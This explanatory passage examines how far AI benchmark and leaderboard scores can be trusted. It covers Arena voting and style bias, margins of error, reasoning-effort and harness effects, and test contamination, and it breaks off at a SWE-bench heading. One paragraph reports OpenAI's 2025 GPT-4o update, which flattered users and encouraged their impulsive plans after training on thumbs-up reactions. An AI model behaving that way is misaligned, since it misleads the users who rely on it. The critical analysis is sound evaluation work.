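### How the leaderboard works in late 2026

Arena has changed several rules since the dispute. In September 2025, it began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The mark stays until enough new votes arrive. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes for a listing. A developer that previews a model on Arena and wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the preview and public versions are identical. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

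Arena did not adopt the main proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and release the one they prefer. New votes should remove most of the luck shown in the table above, but the winning variant may still be the one that best suits voters' taste.

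Votes now have considerable commercial value. Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in June. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the company's annualized revenue had by then reached $100 million, from detailed evaluations that it sells to AI labs and other businesses. Arena therefore has a financial interest in pleasing some of the companies it ranks. It publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work. Outsiders can also try to manipulate the votes. Fleisig and colleagues showed on real arena data that coordinated voting could move some models up by 15 places or more. Arena removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

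Arena still adds new models to its text leaderboard quickly. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as added in November 2026. Since July, Arena has also offered a first-day estimate of a new model's ranking that needs no human votes on that model. The estimate comes from a separate AI model, which Arena trained on past votes to predict which reply people would prefer. The resulting rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with those from live voting, but a model trained on votes learns voters' weaknesses as well as their good judgement.

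A newer leaderboard ranks models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether users download the finished files or have to ask again. These signs come closer to measuring whether the work was useful, though they too depend on what the user notices.

### What voters reward

Voters like long replies. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard tried to separate this preference from the quality of the content. It added the differences in style between two replies to the Bradley-Terry formula:

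log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each *z* measures one difference in style, and each *γ* estimates how much that difference affects votes. For length, *z* starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) give 0.02. Replies of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, because one is twice as long as the other. If longer replies win more often than the models' other results would predict, the fit attributes the extra wins to length and lowers the ratings of models that depend on those wins.

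LMSYS adjusted its rankings for response length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. The adjustment moved xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The adjustment can only account for features that someone has measured. The four it used did not include a confident or flattering tone, or variety of vocabulary. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from compar:IA, a leaderboard backed by the French government. After allowing for other measured features, it identifies variety of vocabulary and bold text as the two most stable correlates of winning.

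The style adjustment can also remove too much. When a model writes out its working on a mathematics problem, its reply is longer and more likely to be right, so some of the wins attributed to length are due to reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this and suggested randomised experiments to settle it. Style also affects votes differently in different settings. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying the adjustment by default to its ranking of models that search the web, while it studied the question.

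A more direct approach is to check whether the replies are true. In July 2026 Arena reported on more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 contests. AI agents looked up each claim on the web and estimated the probability that it was correct. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate, and Arena called the two measures "largely orthogonal", or mostly unrelated. Most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more. The weak relationship is partly understandable, since a reply that says nothing useful contains no false claims and still deserves to lose. But it also suggests that many voters don't notice factual mistakes. Arena users can now switch on a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%.

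*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that in clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to do worse on the qualities most important for safety.

OpenAI had a similar problem with users' approval outside the leaderboard. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", as it admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. According to the company's explanation in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to its training signals, which weakened the signal that had kept such behaviour in check. Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted favourably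 in trial comparisons. The company began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

### What votes measure well

The votes are still not random. For *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, three experts judged a sample of 100 contests. With ties excluded, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because two people can want different things from the same reply.

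Comparisons between models also stay fairly stable as voters' expectations rise. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Rising expectations therefore seem to affect whether voters call both replies bad more than which reply they prefer.

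The same study gives evidence that models have really become better at giving users what they want. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. A lead that large would be hard to explain by luck in private testing alone.

Users keep bringing new prompts to a live leaderboard, so a developer can't raise its model's rating much by having it memorise a fixed list of answers, as it could with a published benchmark. Votes are therefore some evidence that a model can solve new problems, especially where the user can easily tell whether the solution works. Someone who asks for a small web page, for example, can open it and try the buttons.

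Hard reasoning is much more difficult to judge by vote. A person who asks for a proof may be unable to spot a false step in it, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some voters may not read both replies carefully. Voters also rarely have a reason to resubmit a problem with an irrelevant detail changed, so the ratings provide little evidence of whether a model would still answer correctly after such a change.

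Difficult prompts are also a small part of the total. When Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified. Suppose model A wins 70% of the votes on those prompts and half of the rest. Its overall share is 0.055 × 70% + 0.945 × 50%, or 51.1%, which corresponds to a lead of less than 8 points. A model could gain the same lead if slightly better formatting won it 51.1% of the votes on all prompts. The expert ranking avoids this dilution, and Arena says it separates models more sharply, but it still relies on users to recognise which answer is right.

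## How much of a reported gain comes from test settings and chance?

Even when a benchmark has reference answers, its scores change for reasons unrelated to the model. A different set of questions, or just a second run, would have produced a different score. The settings testers choose can also shift a score by tens of points.

### The margin of error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions its authors could have asked. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

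SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. A model that scores 80% on 30 questions, the length of the AIME test, has a standard error of 7.3 points and a margin of about 14. At 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the margin is about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The formula is rough for very small tests and breaks down for scores near 100%, where it gives a margin of almost zero.

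*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how testers can calculate and report such errors. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers do this.

Running the test again and again removes only part of the error. Suppose a model always solves 18 of the 30 questions and gets each of the other 12 right half the time, so it averages 80%. More attempts even out its luck on those 12, but they can't correct for a set of 30 questions that happens to suit the model. With *k* attempts per question,

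SE = √((B + W/k) / n)

Here *B* is the variance in the model's success rate from one question to the next (0.06 in this example), and *W* is the average variance of a single attempt at a question (0.10). The margin is 14 points with one attempt per question, 9.5 with ten, and still 8.8 with a thousand.

Comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their overall scores. Say model A scores 84% and model B 80% on the same 500 questions. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the margin of error on the 4-point difference is 4.8 points, so A's lead could be luck. But suppose A alone solved 35 of the questions and B alone solved 15. The models got the same result on each of the other 450, so those questions add almost nothing to the uncertainty. The margin shrinks to 2.7 points, and A's lead looks real. Readers can't do this calculation from a score table, because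 it requires each model's result on each question.

### Effort, votes and tools

Reasoning effort has a large effect on current models' scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a private testing firm, scored Claude Opus 5.5 on its index of nine tests at 35 with low effort and 58 with maximum effort. The average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Labs tend to publish the higher scores. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra includes the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Taking the best score from several settings also raises the result slightly by chance, as choosing the best of many private variants does on Arena.

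The number of attempts also affects the score, as the gap between pass@1 and pass@8 on the auditing tasks showed. But pass@k credits a model with a right answer even if nobody could pick it out from the wrong ones. With majority voting, the tester instead runs the model many times and submits the most common answer, which doesn't require knowing the reference answer.

Voting can raise a model's score a great deal when its errors are scattered, but it lowers the score when the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the chairs question, 48, on 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up on more than 15%. Its pass@1 is 40%, but a vote over 64 attempts will almost always choose 48. If the model instead subtracts the blue chairs and answers 43 more often than 48, the vote will almost always be wrong.

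Tools can raise a score as much as a new model does. Scientific American reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 38.6% with tools such as code execution and web search. A version that ran several agents on each problem scored 44.4%.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the clearest recent example of a harness effect. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

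OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official test harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used automatic summaries instead of deleting old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

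According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up without provider-specific features to keep comparisons fair. When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard set-up and a "provider" harness, which keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider harness |
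|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort changes scores greatly in one column and hardly at all in the other. More effort can even lower a score, as in the standard harness, where Astra did worse with low effort than with none.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%. Many reports compare this with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did too, but the two scores come from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain and much better evidence of a more capable model.

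The standard harness tests whether a model can decide what to write down and remember, but losing its earlier reasoning after each move is an odd handicap. The provider harness is closer to what customers use. Neither harness is the correct one, and ARC Prize now publishes both results.

### Does extra computation count as better reasoning?

There is a good case that a gain from extra computation reflects better reasoning. A student who checks a proof and repairs a mistake has reasoned better than one who hands in the first draft, and models can use extra computation in much the same way. Elliot Glazer is lead mathematician of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. He read the working from a high-scoring run of OpenAI's o3-mini. It was extremely long, and in some of it the model caught its own errors and backtracked.

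The argument against counting these gains is that the model hasn't changed and the tester has only used more computation. This is most obvious with voting, where no single attempt gets any better. Voting also doesn't make the reasoning steps sounder. If a model always reaches 48 by misreading the chairs question, 48 will win the vote every time.

Whether a gain from test settings should count depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to use a system should count everything it can do at a price they would pay. But a claim that one *model* reasons better than another needs a comparison at similar cost. On the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 5.5 has a higher top score than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but Sol is far ahead at about a dollar per task. Opus scores 58 at maximum effort, compared with 55 for Sol. Sol's 55 costs $1.27 per task, while Opus at low effort costs $0.98 and scores 35.

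### Re-running claimed gains from reinforcement learning

In early 2025, many research groups reported that reinforcement learning had made small models much better at mathematics. This method has a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked these claims in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, using open models, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

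Researchers began with nine models and varied one condition at a time. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, changed scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on five different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, though some of that was probably due to remaining random variation from the seeds.

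The prompt and grader also affected scores. Leaving out the formatting a model is meant to receive around a question lowered its score, and a tight length limit cut answers short. Two common testing packages word prompts and extract final answers differently. Both gave one model 26.6%, but they gave another 22.2% and 17.7%.

Then they re-ran the published models on the same software and hardware, with settings tuned for each model and ten seeds for each AIME test. These are some of the averages. The first model in each group is the one that reinforcement learning started from.

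| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B** | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math 7B** | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but in the re-run none of their models was significantly better than the starting model. Oat-Zero and LIMR gained 7 and 10 points on the 2024 contest and essentially nothing on the 2025 one, which suggests that their training had fitted the older problems. Both improved substantially on larger tests, but Qwen's own ordinary instruction training had achieved about as much or more on most of them. Among the models built on R1-Distill 1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that only DeepScaleR made robust gains on all the benchmarks.

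The paper is slightly too harsh in comparing the gains with the spread of single runs, which is about 5 points either way. An average of ten runs has a seed error of only about 1.5 points, so FastCuRL's 7.6-point lead in 2024 is unlikely to come from chance variation between seeds.

DeepScaleR's gain also shrinks when the models get more attempts at each problem. In a separate comparison, it led the starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt and 0.2 points with ten. On that contest, the training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems that the starting model could already solve occasionally. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR kept half of its 4.4-point lead with ten attempts.

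Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions, held up much better. One such model, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% and 26.0% on the two contests, up from 12.3% and 7.3%. Reinforcement learning contributed indirectly to this result, because many of the worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a large model that had learned to reason that way. The study's results apply to small models and the training recipes of early 2025, so they don't show how much the leading labs gain from reinforcement learning.

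Scores for leading models were still noisy in 2026. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that several numbers had changed within hours. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and later to 83%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the tier has 41 private problems and two public ones. On the private problems, the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. Astra's score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41, did not change and was ahead in every version.

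### Grok 3 and the majority vote

In February 2025, xAI introduced Grok 3 and reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, a contest then only a week old. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) attributes the score to "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", a majority vote over 64 attempts. xAI's chart compared its own models' majority-vote scores with a score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high that did not use voting.

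Without the vote, Grok 3 scored 77.3%, according to Data Phoenix (2025), so the vote added 16 points, or about five of the 30 problems. Tech Edition (2025) reports that both Grok 3 models scored below o3-mini-high on single attempts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too. Tech Edition notes that those charts mostly compared OpenAI's models with one another.

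xAI did disclose the method, and a vote is a legitimate way to use a model. The chart was misleading because only one side had the benefit of it.

### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its o3 model with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other models scored below 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said o3 had achieved this "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (BusinessGhana). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise benchmark claims.

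Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computation, or tested on different problems. The December score may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The margins of error on the two scores would then be about 6 and 3.5 points, too small for chance to explain the 15-point gap.

The released model was also different from the one OpenAI had previewed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released version did significantly worse than the preview on ARC Prize's reasoning tests as well.

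Glazer adds that the December announcement contained two scores for o3, at most 10% and at least 25%. Epoch's result roughly matches the lower one. So OpenAI's higher score was real, but customers couldn't buy that performance, and most readers remembered only the higher score.

The dispute was sharper because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, as Fortune (2025) reported that January. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it hadn't communicated this clearly enough. OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and could see the solutions to all but a held-out set. That access raises a separate worry about training on test material, but the difference in settings could produce a gap like this even without such training.

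### When an index changes its tests

A composite index combines several benchmark scores into one number, usually a weighted average. The index's makers choose the benchmarks and weights, and a different choice can change a model's rank.

In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in fourth place. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model's score as 55, three points behind the leader. On October 27, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index. The model had not changed, but its score fell to 46, twelve points behind the leader, and its rank fell to ninth, according to Pearl's (2026) *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*.

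Version 5 dropped three tests, added two and revised three others. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. Pearl connects this with "benchmaxxing" (preparing models on old test questions), but also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who believes that Chinese labs have given less priority to mathematics and science.

The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* show where most of the 12-point gap comes from. Each contribution below is the difference between the two models' scores on a test, multiplied by that test's weight.

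| Test | Private? | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The 28% is the best score of any open-weight model, and Artificial Analysis counts Kimi as open-weight. More than half of the gap comes from the two public tests, where memorised questions should have helped Kimi if they helped it anywhere. Three of the four tests are entirely or mostly about science and other academic subjects. This pattern fits Hsu's explanation better than benchmaxxing, although the result on the private coding test could reflect both.

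Small leads on such an index mean little. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so a model scoring near 60% has a standard error of up to 6 points. The test counts for 15% of the index, so it alone contributes an error of up to 0.9 points, nearly as large as Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. Six models each led at least one of the nine tests, so other reasonable weights could put a different model first.

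The index also changes often. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already removed GPQA Diamond in September because it was saturated. Such updates keep the index useful, but scores from different versions don't form a single record of progress.

### What makes two scores comparable

For each model in a comparison, a report needs to give:

- **The exact model and effort setting**, and whether customers can use them. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell.
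- **The benchmark's version and number of questions.** In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable.
- **The number of attempts** and whether the score is an average, a best result or a vote.
- **The prompt, tools, harness and grader**, with any limits on length or cost. Epoch AI publishes its full FrontierMath prompt, including a limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem.
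- **The margin of error**, preferably with results for each question so that others can make a paired comparison.

Two scores can come from different settings if the tester wants to study that difference, but the report has to make it clear. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last days before a launch, and that companies should explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a number. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that Astra's system card omits a basic detail, the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. Without it, nobody outside the company can work out the margin of error on the reported 4.2%.

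## How much of a gain comes from having seen test material in training?

Two models can take a test with identical settings and still not compete on equal terms, because one of them may have seen some of the questions in training. Suppose a model solves 70% of the questions it hasn't seen and 95% of those it has. If a fifth of the test was in its training data, it scores 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, a gain of five points with no change in ability. In general,

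score = *u* + *f* × (*s* − *u*)

where *u* is the success rate on unseen questions, *s* the rate on seen ones and *f* the share of the test that the model has seen. A leak adds less to the score of a strong model. One that already solves 95% of unseen questions can gain at most one point from a leak of this size, even if it gets every leaked question right.

People outside a lab rarely know any of these three numbers, so most research on contamination tries to estimate them indirectly.

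### What counts as having seen a question?

Training data can resemble a test question more or less closely. For the question about rows of chairs, it might contain:

- **An exact copy.** A web page reprints the question with its answer, 48.
- **A paraphrase.** A theatre has 8 rows of 8 seats, and workers remove 2 from each row. The answer is still 48.
- **An equivalent problem.** A shop has 12 boxes of 10 eggs, and 3 eggs in each box are broken. The answer is now 84, but the method is the same.
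- **Practice in the test's format.** The model trains on thousands of other short word problems that end in a single number.

A model that has seen a copy or paraphrase of a test question in training can answer it from memory. Training on an equivalent problem teaches the model a method, and practice with the test's format mostly teaches it what kind of answer the grader accepts.

Researchers define contamination differently. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, count paraphrases as contamination, but they call it genuine capability when practice on problems with changed numbers helps a model solve more of them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use a stricter definition, which includes any training problem that would teach a model enough to solve the test question.

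### Searching the data and testing the memory

A developer can search its training data for wording that also appears in a test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. These searches miss nearly everything except copies. Spiesberger and colleagues tried them on paraphrases and equivalent problems that they had already found in a model's training data. The GPT-4 method did best, catching 6.5% of the matches for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.3% of those for MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

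Searching by meaning is more thorough. The developers of IronLLM, a small model, searched part of their data this way and removed the affected test questions. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that scores on most benchmarks hardly changed. But outsiders can't repeat such a check when a company keeps its training data secret.

They can instead show the model part of a question and see whether it produces the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave two open models the first 60% of each question in several mathematics tests. The table shows how often the models completed the question word for word.

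| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, which is very hard to explain without memorization. The last two tests were released after the model.

This method can raise false alarms if the model sees too much of the question, because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, even though it was released before the contest. The method also misses paraphrases. When Lan and colleagues tried a similar test on questions that a Qwen model had trained on, rewording the questions roughly halved the success rate. Other detectors check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to a test's exact wording. *Obscuring Data Contamination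 Through Translation* (2026) describes such signals as weak in modern models and easily upset by small changes in wording.

### GSM1k, a matched new test

The most convincing check is to write a new test that is as hard as the old one. Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new test, GSM1k. People wrote all 1,205 of its problems without using language models.

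The researchers worked to match GSM1k to GSM8K, giving it a similar spread of solution lengths and answer sizes. People who tried to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8K problems succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K each scored about the same on both tests.

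Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had memorised some of the benchmark. But the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for this: leading developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or their models may have learned to reason well enough that seeing the test made no difference. They favour the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Any drop would also have been small, because the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K and even a large leak could have added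 only a few points.

Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k. These results are for 2024 models on an easy test, so we can't infer from them how much contamination adds to current scores on harder tests.

### Cutting off the written reasoning

A model that has memorised an answer should be able to give it without any working. Lan and colleagues use this to detect paraphrased test questions in training data. They make the model answer immediately, then compare its accuracy on the original questions and on versions with new wording and numbers. A model that is good at mental arithmetic should do equally well on both, while one that has memorised answers should do better on the originals.

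One test compared models' scores on original questions with their scores on paraphrased and renumbered versions. It included two models whose developers had disclosed training them on part of MATH, a set of contest problems. When DeepSeek-Math answered without writing out its working, it got 37% of those training questions right, 30% of the paraphrases and 20% of the renumbered versions. On GSM1k, which is newer than the model, it did no better on the original questions than on the altered ones.

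The researchers turn the statistical significance of the gap, *p*, into a "contamination confidence":

B = 1 / (−e × *p* × ln *p*)

confidence = B / (1 + B)

This applies when *p* is below about 0.37. For larger values, the confidence stays at 50%. At *p* = 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, B is 2.5 and the confidence is 71%. The confidence is the highest probability of contamination that the result can support if we start with even odds.

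GPT-4o solved 38% of the original MATH-500 problems and 33% of the renumbered versions, and the confidence was about 98%. GPT-5.1 scored 40% and 38%, which is not clear evidence of contamination. Lan and colleagues don't know why the two models differ.

The method only works on questions with numbers that can be changed, and with closed models it depends on the model obeying an instruction not to show working. It also doesn't measure how much having seen the questions added to the ordinary score. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on GSM8K questions, and when it had to answer without showing working, it clearly did better on them than on renumbered ones. When it could write out its reasoning, it solved 95.8% of the originals and 96.2% of the renumbered versions. Lan and colleagues conclude that reasoning hides memorisation, but the same figures show that a model can remember test questions without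 scoring measurably higher on them.

### Soft contamination

Spiesberger and colleagues call paraphrases and equivalent problems "soft contamination." They studied Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers publish the training data. They searched all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier text, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged which were true equivalents.

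Every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one equivalent. One MBPP problem, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a routine exercise that any large collection of code is likely to contain. The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

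To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on equivalents of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark. These are the results for one type of equivalent per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Before training | Half with equivalents in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
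|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 22 points even on the half it was not trained on, so holding back some of a benchmark's questions would not reveal this kind of gain. The model did get better at reasoning in the most modest sense, since it solved new problems of the same kind.

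Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain "shallow" because it did not carry over to the related test. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test, which may have been too hard to show any improvement. The gain did carry over on MBPP, by 12 points. Training on ZebraLogic paraphrases had little effect on anything. The evidence that soft contamination produces only narrow skills therefore comes mainly from MuSR and is fairly weak.

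A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The researchers estimated that the Olmo data contained about four equivalents of each MBPP problem per 10,000 training examples. They reproduced this rate for MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 examples with four equivalents each of 125 MuSR questions. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR questions than they did after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the model got worse after clean training.

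The rate is realistic for each question, but it makes MuSR-style stories 5% of the whole training set. The researchers found no such stories in Olmo's real data. The experiment shows what could happen if they were as common as basic Python exercises, which may be true of some labs' synthetic training data.

### Can damaged questions bring back a memory?

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models for contamination with 100 multiple-choice questions in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passes the full question to a second copy, which answers without seeing the original. In the noisy conditions, between one and nine copies each delete part of the question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy receives all of the damaged versions. Song and colleagues reason that damaged questions should not produce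 better answers than a full one. If they do, the fragments have probably triggered a memory of the test.

With one damaged version, five of the 12 models beat their clean scores. With eight versions, ten did. The researchers also counted how many of the 1,200 answers changed:

| Damaged versions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 150 | −3.2 points |
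| 9 | 180 | 116 | +5.3 points |

A simpler explanation than memory is that the nine copies delete different parts of a question, so together they may restore nearly all of it, and reading it in several wordings may help the model. The average score was lower with one damaged version than with one full version, as it should be on a clean test. The experiment did not include nine full versions or a set of questions known to be new, either of which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Until someone runs those comparisons, the result is weak evidence of contamination.

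### Random rewards and leaked mathematics

Leaked questions can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. This is odd because random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. The same training did little for Llama models.

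Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500, a test that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often complete from memory. They then generated long arithmetic problems with random numbers, which the model could not have seen. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve answers it already knew.

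Part of the apparent gain in mathematics came from training getting the model used to the standard chat format. Before training, the model did much worse on MATH-500 with that formatting than without it.

The conclusion is plausible, but the new problems are pure calculation, while MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry and other subjects. A cleaner comparison would use new problems of the same kind. The re-run of small models by Hochlehnert and colleagues comes close to this, since two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the 2024 problems from memory and none of the 2025 ones, which fits the explanation by Wu and colleagues well. Real learning from reinforcement learning is still possible, since correct rewards worked on the new arithmetic problems.

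### SWE-bench Verified

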